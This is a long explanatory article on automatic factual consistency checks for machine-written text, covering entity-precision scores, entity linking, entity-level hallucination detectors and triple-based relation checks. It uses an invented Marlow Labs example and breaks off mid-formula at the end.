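# Checking generated text by its named entities and relations, and the errors this misses

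## What it means to check generated text against a source

Factual consistency checking means deciding whether a machine-written text agrees with the document it draws on. It applies whenever a language model works from given material, such as when it summarizes a news article or answers a question about a contract. A model can write a fluent sentence that the material does not support, which researchers call unfaithful, or a hallucination. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, had annotators judge 2,044 sentences from machine-written summaries and found about 15 percent unfaithful. The rate was 6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 32 percent for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model.

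A person can check a summary by reading it beside the article, but nobody can do that for millions of summaries. Many automatic checks therefore extract only the names in the text and the relations it states between them, and compare these with the source document. This makes the comparison easy to carry out and explain, but it leaves out part of what the sentences mean, so the check can miss errors in that part.

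The document, or set of documents, is the *source*. The text under examination is the *output*. An output has *factual consistency* when the source supports everything the output states. Take an invented source of four sentences:

> Orla Finch founded Marlow Labs in 2011. Marlow Labs sued Teska in 2019. The court dismissed the case in 2021. Finch then resigned.

"Marlow Labs took Teska to court" is consistent with this source. "Marlow Labs won its case against Teska" is not.

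### Agreement and truth

Suppose that Marlow Labs has its offices in Leeds and an output says so. The statement is true but fails the check, because nothing in the four sentences supports it. A false statement can also pass, for example if the source gives the wrong founding year and the output repeats it.

*TRUE* (2022), a comparison of twelve automatic measures on eleven datasets, adopts this strict reading because checking a claim against a given text is better defined than checking whether it is true in the world. The latter depends on the knowledge, values and beliefs of the person judging. The rule applies only to factual information, not to opinions or small talk.

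Some researchers want a less strict rule. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss a BBC article about the choice of Zac Goldsmith as a candidate for mayor of London. The article doesn't give the year of the election, but the journalist's one-sentence summary and one model's summary both correctly give it as 2016. They call the added year an *extrinsic* hallucination because it comes from outside the source. An *intrinsic* hallucination misuses material in the source, as when another model called Sadiq Khan, a candidate in the article, a "former London mayor". Maynez and colleagues found no consensus on whether a summary may contain true additions, but they favoured allowing them where they improve the summary. In their data, over 90 percent of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong, so this allowance would have excused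 few of them.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the difference out for question answering. Let R be the reference text and c a claim in an answer. R ⊨ c means that R gives sufficient evidence for c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that R contradicts c. Two criteria for a hallucination are then possible:

- Faithfulness: the answer contains some claim c for which R ⊨ c does not hold.
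- Factual correctness: the answer contains some claim c for which R ⊨ ¬c holds, or some specific claim that is false.

A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference counts as a hallucination under faithfulness but not under factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues consider faithfulness the wrong criterion for open questions with short reference answers, because it penalises good answers. They accept that it is often what people want to measure in summarisation and in answering from retrieved documents. Factual consistency, as defined above, is also based on faithfulness.

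### Supported, contradicted, unsettled

A source can fail to support a claim without contradicting it. The source about Marlow Labs supports "Finch founded a company", contradicts "Marlow Labs has never sued anyone", and does not settle whether Teska has more than a hundred employees. Contradicted and unsettled claims both break factual consistency, but an editor can use the source to correct only the contradicted ones. The editor has to remove an unsettled claim or find support for it elsewhere.

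These distinctions are usually drawn using *entailment*. One text entails another when a reader of the first would conclude that the second is true. For example, "Marlow Labs sued Teska in 2019" entails "Marlow Labs took legal action against Teska". Entailment in one direction does not guarantee it in the other. Here, the second sentence does not entail the first, because the legal action may not have been a lawsuit or happened in 2019. Entailment is also looser than logical proof. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, from a series of competitions that shaped the field, requires only that a human reader would typically infer that the second text is most likely true.

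The 2008 round of the same series made three verdicts part of its main task: entailment, contradiction and unknown. *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, by Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues, gives examples from the round's thousand pairs of texts. A report that falling food prices had pushed down British inflation contradicts "Food prices are on the increase". Another report mentions that Admiral Kuroyedov was in charge of the Russian navy during the Kursk submarine disaster and was being replaced. The right verdict for "Kuroyedov caused the Kursk disaster" was unknown, because the report contains both names but does not state that he caused the disaster.

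Human judges do not always agree on whether a text supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it unsettled. The organisers of the 2008 round discarded every pair on which their three annotators differed, and some of the disputes were about whether a text contradicted a claim or merely failed to settle it. Background knowledge also makes it harder to separate supported claims from unsettled ones. Ding and colleagues describe an article in which the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wears "a green jacket" in 1963 and collects his sixth in 1986. A summary credited Nicklaus with six wins at the Masters Tournament. Readers who know that the winner receives a green jacket will find the summary fully supported, but others have to look it up. Ding and colleagues created a separate class for claims that the source entails only in combination with outside knowledge, and about 9 percent of their sentences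 fell into it. That share is large compared with the 15 percent that were plainly unfaithful, so any checker's score depends partly on how its builders chose to treat such sentences.

### The parts of a statement

A *named entity* is a person, organisation, place or other thing that a text refers to by a proper name. In the sentence "Steve Jobs is the founder of Apple", an example from *A Survey on Semantic Processing Techniques* (2023), software that finds named entities should label Steve Jobs as a person and Apple as an organisation. It does not label "founder", the word that states how the two are related. Many tools also count dates and amounts of money as named entities, as *Annotation Guidelines for Corpus Novelties* (2024) notes, so some checkers treat "2019" as an entity and others do not.

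The *predicate* is the word or phrase for what happened or what is true, such as "sued" in the second sentence of the source. Its *arguments* are the participants it relates, here Marlow Labs (the plaintiff) and Teska (the defendant). *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) uses a further distinction from linguistics between the core participants, without which the event makes no sense, and circumstances such as time and place.

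A *triple* puts a predicate and its two arguments in a fixed order: (Marlow Labs, sued, Teska). The order matters, because (Teska, sued, Marlow Labs) is a different claim. *REFCHECKER* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) uses triples as the unit for checking language models' answers. This triple has no place for the year of the lawsuit, 2019, so an extractor must either put it in a second triple or lose it.

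### Four steps from text to score

Checkers work in quite different ways, but most follow the same sequence. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) uses four recent methods for checking summaries, and all four split the summary into small claims and then verify each claim against evidence. Preparation and scoring, counted as separate steps, bring the total to four.

The checker extracts units from the output. These may be names, triples, or *atomic claims*, which are short sentences stating one fact each. *HalluGraph* (Noël, Sedou and colleagues, 2025), a checker for legal documents, uses standard software to find the names and a small language model to write out the triples. It does the same to the source so that units of the same kind can be compared.

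*Normalising* the text includes linking expressions that refer to the same thing, which is called resolving *coreference*. "Finch" and "Orla Finch" must count as one person, and "the case" must be linked to the lawsuit against Teska. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) requires every claim to be free of unresolved pronouns and missing predicates before checking begins, and *DecMetrics* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite each claim until it makes sense alone. Normalising also introduces errors. *FIRME* (2026), a system that turns investor documents into a graph of entities and relations, mapped about 22 percent of name mentions to a wrong standard form, compared with 17 percent for another system using the same language model.

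In the matching step, the checker looks for each unit in the source. For a name, Noël and colleagues require the same normalised text and the same type, so a person cannot match a company. For a triple, they require matching arguments and a compatible relation. Other checkers give the unit and the source to a model that returns one of the three verdicts.

The checker then combines its verdicts on individual units into a score, most commonly the proportion of units that the source supports. If an output copies the four sentences about Marlow Labs but changes one so that Teska sues Marlow Labs, the source supports three of its four claims and the score is 0.75. If the same mistake were the only one in an output of forty claims, the score would be 0.975. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* is stricter and counts a whole answer as unfaithful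 if any claim in it is. Hu and colleagues can report the share of each verdict or flag any answer that contains a contradiction. Noël and colleagues take a weighted average of a score for names and a score for relations, with about 70 percent of the weight on names.

Because the units come from the output and omission does not count as an inconsistency, a summary that leaves out the lawsuit can still get full marks. Some older measures combine consistency and omission in one score. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) describes comparisons of triples that use an F1 score, which also falls when the output leaves out facts in the source.

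### Six faulty outputs

Each of the following sentences departs from the source about Marlow Labs in one chosen way.

- Wrong name: "Marlow Labs sued Norvik in 2019."
- Wrong predicate: "Marlow Labs acquired Teska in 2019."
- Swapped roles: "Teska sued Marlow Labs in 2019."
- Negation: "The court did not dismiss the case in 2021."
- Wrong order: "Finch resigned, and the court then dismissed the case."
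- Invented cause: "The court dismissed the case because Finch had resigned."

Norvik is the only name in the six sentences that does not occur in the source. The dates all occur there too, and the negated sentence contains no proper name. A check that only looks up names will therefore flag Norvik and pass the other five sentences. The same limit applies to people who mark errors by hand if they may highlight only entities. According to *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), such a scheme cannot represent a mistake in a verb, an adjective or a common noun.

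All six sentences fail factual consistency, but strictly speaking the source contradicts only three of them. It directly contradicts the negation and the wrong order. It also contradicts the invented cause, since "had resigned" puts the resignation before the dismissal. It leaves the other three unsettled. Marlow Labs could have sued Norvik as well as Teska, or bought Teska in the year it sued, and Teska could have sued back. Many readers would still call the swapped roles a contradiction, because they would naturally assume the output is meant to report the same lawsuit.

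### Seven categories of error

Pagnoni and colleagues defined seven categories to describe mistakes more finely than "consistent" and "inconsistent" do. Annotators applied these categories to 2,250 machine-written summaries of news articles. The table uses the original abbreviations and gives another invented example where none of the six sentences fits a category.

| Category | What is wrong | Example |
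|---|---|---|
| Predicate error (PredE) | The predicate does not agree with the source | "acquired Teska"; "did not dismiss the case" |
| Entity error (EntE) | A main argument of the predicate, or an attribute of that argument, is wrong | "sued Norvik"; "Teska sued Marlow Labs" |
| Circumstance error (CircE) | The time, place, manner or another detail around the predicate is wrong | "Marlow Labs sued Teska in 2018." |
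| Coreference error (CorefE) | A pronoun or similar expression refers to the wrong thing, or to nothing | "Marlow Labs sued Teska. She then resigned." |
| Discourse link error (LinkE) | The connection between statements is wrong, for instance their order in time or a causal link | "Finch resigned, and the court then dismissed the case"; "because Finch had resigned" |
| Out of article error (OutE) | The statement contains information that is not in the source | "Teska employs 400 people." |
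| Grammatical error (GramE) | The grammar is so broken that the sentence has no clear meaning | "The case dismissed have court." |

Norvik could be classed as an out of article error, because Pagnoni and colleagues also use that category for entities that the article never mentions. But their definition of an entity error fits better, because the source does report that Marlow Labs sued a company in 2019, and the output names the wrong one.

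The definition of entity errors explicitly includes swapped roles, so the category's name is a little misleading. "Teska sued Marlow Labs" contains two correct entities but reverses their roles. A checker might catch every wrong name, such as "Norvik", and miss every reversal, and a single figure for entity errors would not show this.

Negation has no category of its own. When Pagnoni and colleagues planted altered sentences to test whether their annotators were paying attention, they treated negated statements as predicate errors, and the table follows them. A figure for predicate errors can therefore include both wrong verbs and right verbs with "not" in front of them. One could also argue for putting "did not" among the circumstances, because the definitions include modality there, meaning whether a text presents something as actual, possible or required.

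The scheme is still in use, with changes. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) drop the grammatical category, because it concerns fluency, and use a language model to generate errors of the other six kinds. To make a discourse link error, the model reverses the direction of a time or cause link between two events. The wrong-order sentence about Finch was made this way. The resignation and the dismissal are both in the source, but the sentence reverses their order. *Where did you get that?* (2025), a study of summaries for analysts, keeps the categories for predicates, entities, circumstances, outside information and grammar, but has none for links between statements, so the wrong order and the invented cause would both have to be classed as "others".

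## Checking whether the names in a text occur in its source

The simplest consistency check looks only for names that the source lacks, such as Norvik. It has three steps:

1. Run named-entity recognition on the output, so that software marks each name and its type.
2. Look up each name in the source.
3. Report the share of names found.

Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, wrote this share, the *entity precision* of the output, as a formula:

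> N(h ∩ s) / N(h)

Here h is the output and s is the source. N(h) is the number of names in the output, and N(h ∩ s) is the number of those names that have a match in the source.

The score depends heavily on what counts as a match. Under their rule, a name of several words matches if any word or run of words from it occurs in the source, ignoring capitalisation. A stop word such as "the" does not count as a match on its own. "Barack Obama" in a summary therefore matches an article that has only "Obama". The rule covers people, organisations, places, buildings, events, and national, religious or political groups. It excludes dates, times and numbers because they can be written in many ways, which makes them difficult to match.

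The table applies the rule to the six faulty sentences about Marlow Labs and to the wrong date from the list of error categories.

| Output | Names found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Marlow Labs sued Norvik in 2019." | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |
| "Marlow Labs acquired Teska in 2019." | 2 of 2 | 1.0 |
| "Teska sued Marlow Labs in 2019." | 2 of 2 | 1.0 |
| "The court did not dismiss the case in 2021." | no names | undefined |
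| "Finch resigned, and the court then dismissed the case." | 1 of 1 | 1.0 |
| "The court dismissed the case because Finch had resigned." | 1 of 1 | 1.0 |
| "Marlow Labs sued Teska in 2018." | 2 of 2 | 1.0 |

The sentence with swapped roles scores 1.0 because the formula counts names regardless of who sued whom. The negated sentence contains no names, so its score is 0/0, and a program needs a convention for such outputs. An output made of the first six sentences would score 0.875, since seven of its eight names are in the source, although every sentence is inconsistent with the source.

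The wrong date passes only because the rule skips dates. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a machine-written summary with this kind of error, which dates an event to 2007, a year the article never mentions. A check that included dates would catch both that error and the "2018" above. It would still pass "Marlow Labs sued Teska in 2011", because 2011 appears in the source as the founding year.

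### Early results on news summaries

Nan and colleagues first checked summaries written by people. About 97 percent of the names in the summaries occurred in the source articles in CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news articles with summaries, but only about 79 percent did in XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. An XSum summary is often the article's own first sentence, which is removed from the source, so a name that appears only in that sentence is missing from the source. A model trained on XSum therefore learns from summaries in which about one name in five does not occur in the source.

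Nan and colleagues therefore filtered the training data. They deleted every summary sentence that contained an unmatched name, and dropped the whole pair if no sentence was left. This removed about a third of XSum. They then trained BART, a language model from 2019, once on the full data and once on the filtered data. Filtering raised the entity precision of its XSum summaries from 93.6 to 98.2 percent, with almost no change in how closely they resembled the human summaries. For instance, when trained on the full data, BART compared coffee drinkers in Italy and the Netherlands with "those in the UK", which the article never mentions, but its summary of the same article left out the UK when it was trained on the filtered data.

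The experiment shows that the model learned to avoid unmatched names, but not that it made fewer errors of other kinds, because the same matching rule selected the training data and scored the result. The filter was also applied to the test articles, leaving only those whose human summary used names from the article.

Nan and colleagues tested the score's accuracy by checking ten XSum summaries by hand, and found no mistakes in recognising or matching names. An XSum summary contains about two names on average, so the check covered roughly twenty names. No mistakes in twenty is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14 percent.

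An entity precision score means little unless it is reported with its matching rule and list of entity types. Xiao and Carenini (2022), in *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency*, later used the same formula but compared the names recognised in the summary with the names recognised in the article. For the human summaries they reported 39.85 percent in XSum, about half the earlier figure, and about 80 percent in CNN/DailyMail. They also counted more names per summary in XSum, 2.7 against 2.1, so they probably included types that the earlier rule skips.

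*Evaluating Small Decoder-Only Language Models for Grammar Correction and Text Simplification* (2026) still uses the plain check. It counts a name as hallucinated if it appears in the model's output but not in its input, and reports the share of outputs with at least one such name. In grammar correction, this may penalise a model for correcting a misspelled name, since the corrected spelling no longer matches the input.

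### Wrong names that pass

Matching on any word of a name lets through wrong names that share a word with the source. If an article mentions only Barack Obama, a summary about Michelle Obama passes, because "Obama" occurs in the article. The check would also have missed the one error it caught in the running example if the output had said "Marlow Labs sued Norvik Labs". The word "Labs" would have matched, and the sentence would have scored 1.0.

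Requiring the full name would stop both errors, but it would also wrongly flag "Barack Obama" when the article has only "Obama".

A wrong name can also pass because the recogniser never marks it. An unmarked name is left out of both the numerator and the denominator, so missing a false name raises the score. Recognition is hardest outside news, because the names there are unlike those in common training data. In *Named Entity Inclusion in Abstractive Text Summarization*, Berezin and Batura (2023) trained a recogniser for the tasks, methods and metrics that scientific papers mention. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed and spurious names, was only 0.51 out of 1. They reported that 93 percent of the entities in their model's summaries were correct, but this figure is hard to interpret because the recogniser was so weak.

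### Correct names that fail

A source can support a name without containing it. If an article uses "France" or "Britain" and its summary uses "French" or "UK", a check for matching words lowers the summary's score for a harmless change of wording.

Other cases depend on what the reader knows. Xiao and Carenini discuss an article about a statue in Portsmouth. A model's summary of it described a campaign to keep the statue "in Hampshire". Portsmouth is in Hampshire, but the article doesn't mention the county, and Xiao and Carenini count the name as an inconsistency and an unnecessary generalisation. The green jacket in the golf summary raised the same problem.

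Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, measured how often a name without support in the source is nevertheless true. They took 2,838 names from 800 XSum summaries by BART and sorted them by hand, searching the web where the article did not settle the matter:

- 67.7 percent followed from the article.
- 15.5 percent did not follow from the article but were true.
- 14.8 percent did not follow from the article and were false or impossible to confirm.
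- 1.9 percent came from the article but were misused, such as "Swansea" as the site of a power station when the article gave it as a man's home.

Roughly half of the names that went beyond the article were therefore true. For example, one summary had "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker" where the article had only "Mr Juncker". Maynez and colleagues found a much higher error rate, with over 90 percent of extrinsic hallucinations wrong. The two results are hard to compare, because they marked stretches of text, sometimes a whole summary, and a long stretch is more likely than a single name to contain something false.

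On the same labels, plain look-up agreed with the annotators on whether the article supports a name in 92.9 percent of cases. Answering "supported" every time would have been right in about 69 percent. A classifier by Cao and colleagues adds to the look-up the probability that a language model fills in the name from the rest of the summary alone, and the probability that it does so when it also has the article. It reached 93.1 percent, almost no improvement. The classifier helped more in judging whether a name was factually correct, where it was right in 91.0 percent of cases. Look-up was right in only 81.3 percent, because it treats every name absent from the article as false.

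Cao and colleagues left the misused names, which look-up cannot catch, out of the experiment that produced the 92.9 percent. These names were so rare here that including them would have lowered the figure by only about two points.

Models seem to learn to add true names from their training data. Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022), in *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, trace this to the many human summaries that contain true names absent from their articles, and regard these names as world knowledge that connects the things an article mentions. Filtering by entity removes such names along with the false ones. That is right if the aim is strict agreement with the source, but it also removes information some readers would want, such as who Mr Juncker was.

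### What entity linking adds

Entity linking lets a checker compare the entities that names refer to instead of the words themselves. For each name, a linker collects candidate entries from a knowledge base such as Wikidata and uses the context to choose one, since "Paris" might be the French capital or Paris Hilton. The checker then compares the entries chosen for the two texts. Michelle and Barack Obama no longer match, while "WHO" and "World Health Organization" do. The knowledge base may also record facts, such as that Portsmouth is in Hampshire. A checker that uses these facts accepts more true statements, but it no longer tests agreement with the source alone.

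Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, use an entity score that compares the output with both its source and a human summary. The score relies on exact matches and expanded acronyms, so it did not match "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction". In their medical example, a faithful summary full of synonyms therefore scored 0.27, while one with invented conditions scored 0.30. Mapping each term to its entry in a medical thesaurus raised the scores to 0.47 and 0.35, which put the faithful summary ahead. Across 50 medical articles, however, the average gain was only 0.007.

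Without the mapping, the entity score barely correlated with human ratings of consistency for individual news summaries. The correlation was 0.058 across 1,600 summaries, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. MiniCheck, which tests whether the source entails each sentence, reached 0.38. Both figures are low partly because over 80 percent of the summaries had the top rating, which left little variation to predict.

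Linking also introduces errors. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) reports that language models invent codes when they link terms to SNOMED CT, a catalogue of medical concepts. At least half of the terms that most often received invented codes also occur in the hand-labelled data, so poor recognition of the terms does not explain the invented codes. A purpose-built linker in the same comparison invented none, but it chose the wrong concept about 12 percent of the time even when given the exact words to link. A small company like Marlow Labs may also have no entry to link to.

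### Entity-level detectors of 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors give each entity a graded suspicion score, and many use "entity" for much more than names. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) built a test set, HalluEntity, from 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. It contains 18,785 entities, about 15 percent of them hallucinated. An entity can be any meaningful unit, such as "strategic thinking". The labels come from single-fact claims that had already been checked. If "He was born on March 9, 1941" is true and "He was born in Ramos Mejia" is false, the date counts as correct and the place as hallucinated. OpenAI's GPT-4o transferred the verdicts to the text, and people corrected its labels.

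Yeh and colleagues then tested whether a language model's uncertainty about each word can reveal these errors without a source. One of their two main measures, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong entity gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. Using only the probability of the words gave 0.57. The best method, which also weighs key words and carries suspicion scores forward from earlier words, reached 0.78. At its best setting, it found 66 percent of the wrong entities, but only 38 percent of the entities it flagged were wrong.

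Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained a small classifier to detect hallucinated entities from a model's internal activations as it writes. To get training labels, they had Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and mark names, dates and citations as supported or not. The strongest version of the classifier, which also adjusts the writing model slightly, reached an AUROC of 0.90 on long answers by Llama-3.3-70B. At a setting that wrongly flags 10 percent of the supported entities, it found about 70 percent of the hallucinated ones. If 15 percent of a thousand entities were hallucinated, the rate in HalluEntity, it would flag about 105 entities correctly and 85 wrongly.

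The labels limit how far these results can be trusted. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84 percent of a sample of only 50 entities. In a test with planted errors, the labelling caught 81 percent of them but also flagged 16 percent of the unchanged entities. The labels also record whether an entity is factually correct rather than whether it occurs in the source, so a detector trained on them may accept a correct name that the source lacks. Obeso and colleagues add that many errors assert a false relation between real entities, and these errors contain no single false entity to detect.

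*Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) checks names, numbers and noun phrases in an answer against the documents retrieved for it. It combines measures of shared wording, similar meaning and matching numbers. To filter out accidental matches, it repeats the comparison after small changes, such as removing punctuation or the best-matching passage. Removing that passage could lead it to reject a correct name that the source mentions only once, as with Teska. The method uses the resulting scores to label unsupported entities in training examples, from which a language model learns to do the checking. The best version reached an average AUROC of 0.88 on three test sets, against 0.76 for REFCHECKER, the triple-based checker. These figures measure how well the method identifies faulty answers, not whether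 it finds the faulty entity in them.

Among these works, *Enoki* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results on HalluEntity. Rather than check names in isolation, it extracts statements of increasing detail and tests each against a reference text. If the text supports "cultivated in China" but not "cultivated in northern China", it flags "northern". The method reached an AUROC of 0.80, little better than the best uncertainty score or a direct prompt to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which reached 0.78. Its area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that rewards raising few false alarms, was much higher, at 0.55 against 0.40 for the uncertainty score and 0.37 for GPT-5.2.

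## Checking relations with extracted triples

If the source text is "Marlow Labs sued Teska" and the output is "Teska sued Marlow Labs", checking only the names finds no error, but comparing triples can show that the two companies have been swapped. When a triple from the output has no match in the source, the checker must determine whether the output got a fact wrong or just mentions a different fact. The best-known measures, published from 2017 to 2020, do this in different ways, and some of them miss the swapped roles.

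### How extractors find triples

The traditional extractor is a pipeline that marks the names in a text, then decides which relation, if any, the text states between each pair. Goodrich, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing The Factual Accuracy of Generated Text*, built one for checking summaries. For each pair of names, their program collects the sentences that contain both and marks one name as the subject and the other as the object. From the marked sentences, a neural network assigns a probability to every relation on a fixed list. Errors accumulate across the stages. If the first stage doesn't recognise Teska as a name, the network never receives the pair, and the pipeline can't produce a triple about the lawsuit.

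Goodrich and colleagues also trained an end-to-end extractor, a model that reads a whole text and outputs its triples in one pass, as a single string with separators between the parts. Given "Person1 was born in Country1. He was a painter", it should output one triple for the birthplace and one for the profession, which requires linking "he" to Person1. REBEL, an extractor from 2021, works the same way. *RED^FM* (2023) presents a multilingual successor with versions for 32 and 400 relations, and *Overcoming the Generalization Limits of SLM Finetuning for Shape-Based Extraction* (2025) still describes the original 406-million-parameter REBEL as a strong baseline.

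Open information extraction finds relations in text without a predefined list of them. Banko, Cafarella and colleagues introduced it in *Open Information Extraction from the Web* (2007) because the older method required people to name each relation they wanted and then write rules or label examples for it. Their system, TextRunner, made a single pass over nine million web pages and collected whatever relations the sentences expressed.

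A later tool, Stanford's OpenIE, which Angeli, Johnson Premkumar and Manning (2015), in *Leveraging Linguistic Structure For Open Domain Information Extraction*, describe, works in three steps:

1. It analyses the grammar of a sentence and splits it into clauses that can stand alone. "Born in a small town, she took the midnight train" becomes one clause about her birth and one about the train.
2. It shortens each clause by deleting words, as long as the shorter version still follows from the original. It can drop "of Austria" from "Heinz Fischer of Austria visits the US", but it has to keep "fake" in "fake praise".
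3. It cuts the short clauses into triples with 14 hand-written patterns. The example gives (she, took, midnight train), (she, born in, small town) and (she, born in, town).

### Fixed schemas and open relations

*A systematic review of relation extraction task since the emergence of Transformers* (Ringwald, Gandon and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between fixed-schema and open extraction. An extractor with a fixed schema can report only the relations on its list. Open extraction is not limited to a list, but its triples are noisier and more repetitive.

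A fixed schema helps a checker mainly because differently worded sentences can yield the same triple. Goodrich and colleagues give the example of a person who "was born in that town". Open extraction turns this into (Person, born in, town). If the other text has "That town is the birthplace of Person", open extraction produces (Town, is the birthplace of, Person), and a program comparing the two triples finds no match. With a fixed schema, both sentences should yield the relation "place of birth", with the person as its subject.

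They also ran both kinds of extractor on an article about Christopher Simon, an Australian actor and producer. Open extraction produced more than thirty triples. Many were near copies, such as (Simon, is producer of, films) and (Simon, is producer of, such films). One was (You, Already directed by, Catherine Hardwicke), a garbled reading of the film title *Miss You Already*. The end-to-end extractor produced four clean triples, for Simon's date of birth, citizenship, birthplace and occupation. But the article lists more than twenty films, plays and television roles, none of which these four triples cover. The check could therefore miss an output that gave Simon a part he never played.

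### Training data from a knowledge base

An extractor with a fixed schema has to learn from examples, and labelling millions of sentences by hand is too expensive. *Distant supervision* produces the labels automatically by comparing text with a database of known facts. *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data* (Mintz, Bills and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method using Freebase, a large public database. If Freebase records that Virginia contains Richmond, "Richmond, the capital of Virginia" becomes a training example for "contains". The resulting extractor found 10,000 new instances of 102 relations, and about 68 percent of these instances were correct.

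*Making Efficient Use of a Domain Expert's Time in Relation Extraction* (2018) states that the method assumes that every sentence mentioning both entities of a known triple expresses its relation, and that every triple missing from the database is false. Neither assumption holds in general. *Neural relation extraction* (2020) gives a counterexample to the first, in which a sentence about a mistake by Bill Gates that cost Microsoft money would count as evidence that Gates founded the company. Mintz and colleagues reduced the problem by pooling all the sentences that mention a given pair of entities, so that one misleading sentence carries less weight.

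Goodrich and colleagues applied the method to Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata. They treated the topic of each article as the subject and every other entity in it as a possible object. They labelled a pair as a positive example if Wikidata had a relation between the two, and as "no relation" otherwise. This produced 2.9 million positive and 34 million negative examples for the pipeline's classifier.

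The extractors look mediocre when measured against labels of this kind. Precision is the share of extracted triples that match a label, and recall is the share of labelled triples that the extractor finds.

| Extractor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline with relation classifier | 63.5% | 68.6% |
| End-to-end | 71.7% | 56.2% |
| End-to-end, after removing sentences without entities | 72.2% | 61.0% |

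Results for individual relations differ widely from the averages. The plain end-to-end extractor reached 93 percent precision and 98 percent recall on dates of birth, but only 59 percent precision and 49 percent recall on film cast members.

Some apparent mistakes come from gaps in Wikidata. The labels for the article about Christopher Simon did not include his occupation, so the correct triple (Christopher Simon, occupation, Actor) counted as an error. Two people checked such cases in 30 random articles and found that 78 percent of the end-to-end extractor's supposed errors were correct. If that rate held throughout, and if every triple that matched a label was correct, the extractor's true precision would be about 94 percent. For the pipeline, where 47 percent of the supposed errors were correct, it would be about 80 percent.

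Later datasets have the same weakness. The data behind REBEL also came from aligning Wikipedia with Wikidata. According to *GenIE* (2021), its makers used an entailment model to remove triples that the text did not support. Yet when Josifoski, Šakota and colleagues checked 50 of its texts by hand for *Exploiting Asymmetry for Synthetic Training Data Generation* (2023), they found that about 70 percent of the facts in the texts had no label and that the texts did not express 44 percent of the labelled triples. In the dataset as a whole, half of the relations occurred at most 34 times, while the most common one occurred more than 700,000 times. A model trained on such data tends to ignore much of what a text states and to do well only on common relations.

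Josifoski and colleagues reversed the process by starting from sets of triples and having a language model write a text for each set. In their best collection, only 15 percent of the facts in the texts lacked a label, and 22 percent of the labelled triples did not appear in the texts.

### Text written from a table

Comparison is easiest when the source is a table, because its facts are already structured and only the output needs an extractor. In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) checked basketball game reports that systems had generated from tables of statistics. Each record has an entity, a value and a type, such as Russell Westbrook, 50 and points.

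Wiseman and colleagues' extractor pairs each player, team or city in a sentence with each number in it, then classifies the pair as one of the record types or as unrelated. If a report states that the Atlanta Hawks beat the Miami Heat 103–95, the extractor should find the record (Miami Heat, 95, points). The *relation generation* score is the share of distinct extracted records that are also in the table, and they report it with the number of matching records. No extracted records are filtered out, so any that are missing from the table lower the score.

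The extractor was over 90 percent accurate on new texts but found only about 60 percent of the relations that the tables supported. Reports by human writers scored 92 percent, and a simple program that inserted numbers into fixed sentences scored 99 percent. The neural systems scored from 47 to 71 percent.

To test these scores, raters counted the supported and contradicted facts in individual sentences from 20 games. For the weakest neural system, they found 1.65 supported and 2.31 contradicted facts per sentence, so 42 percent of the facts were correct, compared with a relation generation score of 48 percent. For the system with the highest score, 69 percent, the raters' counts give 67 percent. The agreement was worse for the human reports, which scored 92 percent but had 74 percent correct by the raters' counts. The raters may have made mistakes, or the human writers may have included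 facts that the extractor cannot represent.

One machine-written report described the Houston Rockets as winning "in front of their home crowd", although the game was in Salt Lake City. The phrase contains no number to pair with the team, so the extractor probably has nothing to compare with the table. The score therefore mainly covers errors in statistics.

More recent work on this task often doesn't extract triples from the text. Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Semantic Consistency in Data-to-Text Generation*, compared 29 ways to measure whether a text agrees with the triples it came from. All of them work without extracting triples from the text, and instead compare wording or numerical representations of meaning, or use a language model's rating. The best correlations with human ratings were 0.64 and 0.73 on two collections of 100 texts each. The correlations for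 ROUGE measures, which count the words or phrases that two texts share, were at most 0.39.

### Factual accuracy as a share of matching triples

When the comparison text is prose, triples have to be extracted from both it and the generated text. Goodrich and colleagues compared each machine-written summary with a *reference summary*, one written by people, rather than with the full source. The machine-written summaries were opening sections for Wikipedia articles, and the references were the articles' real opening sections.

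Let T be the set of triples from the reference and G the set from the output. The measure first applies a filter. A triple in G stays only if some triple in T has the same subject and the same relation, whatever its object. The same rule applies to T in reverse. With T′ and G′ for the filtered sets, the factual accuracy is

> |T′ ∩ G′| / |G′|

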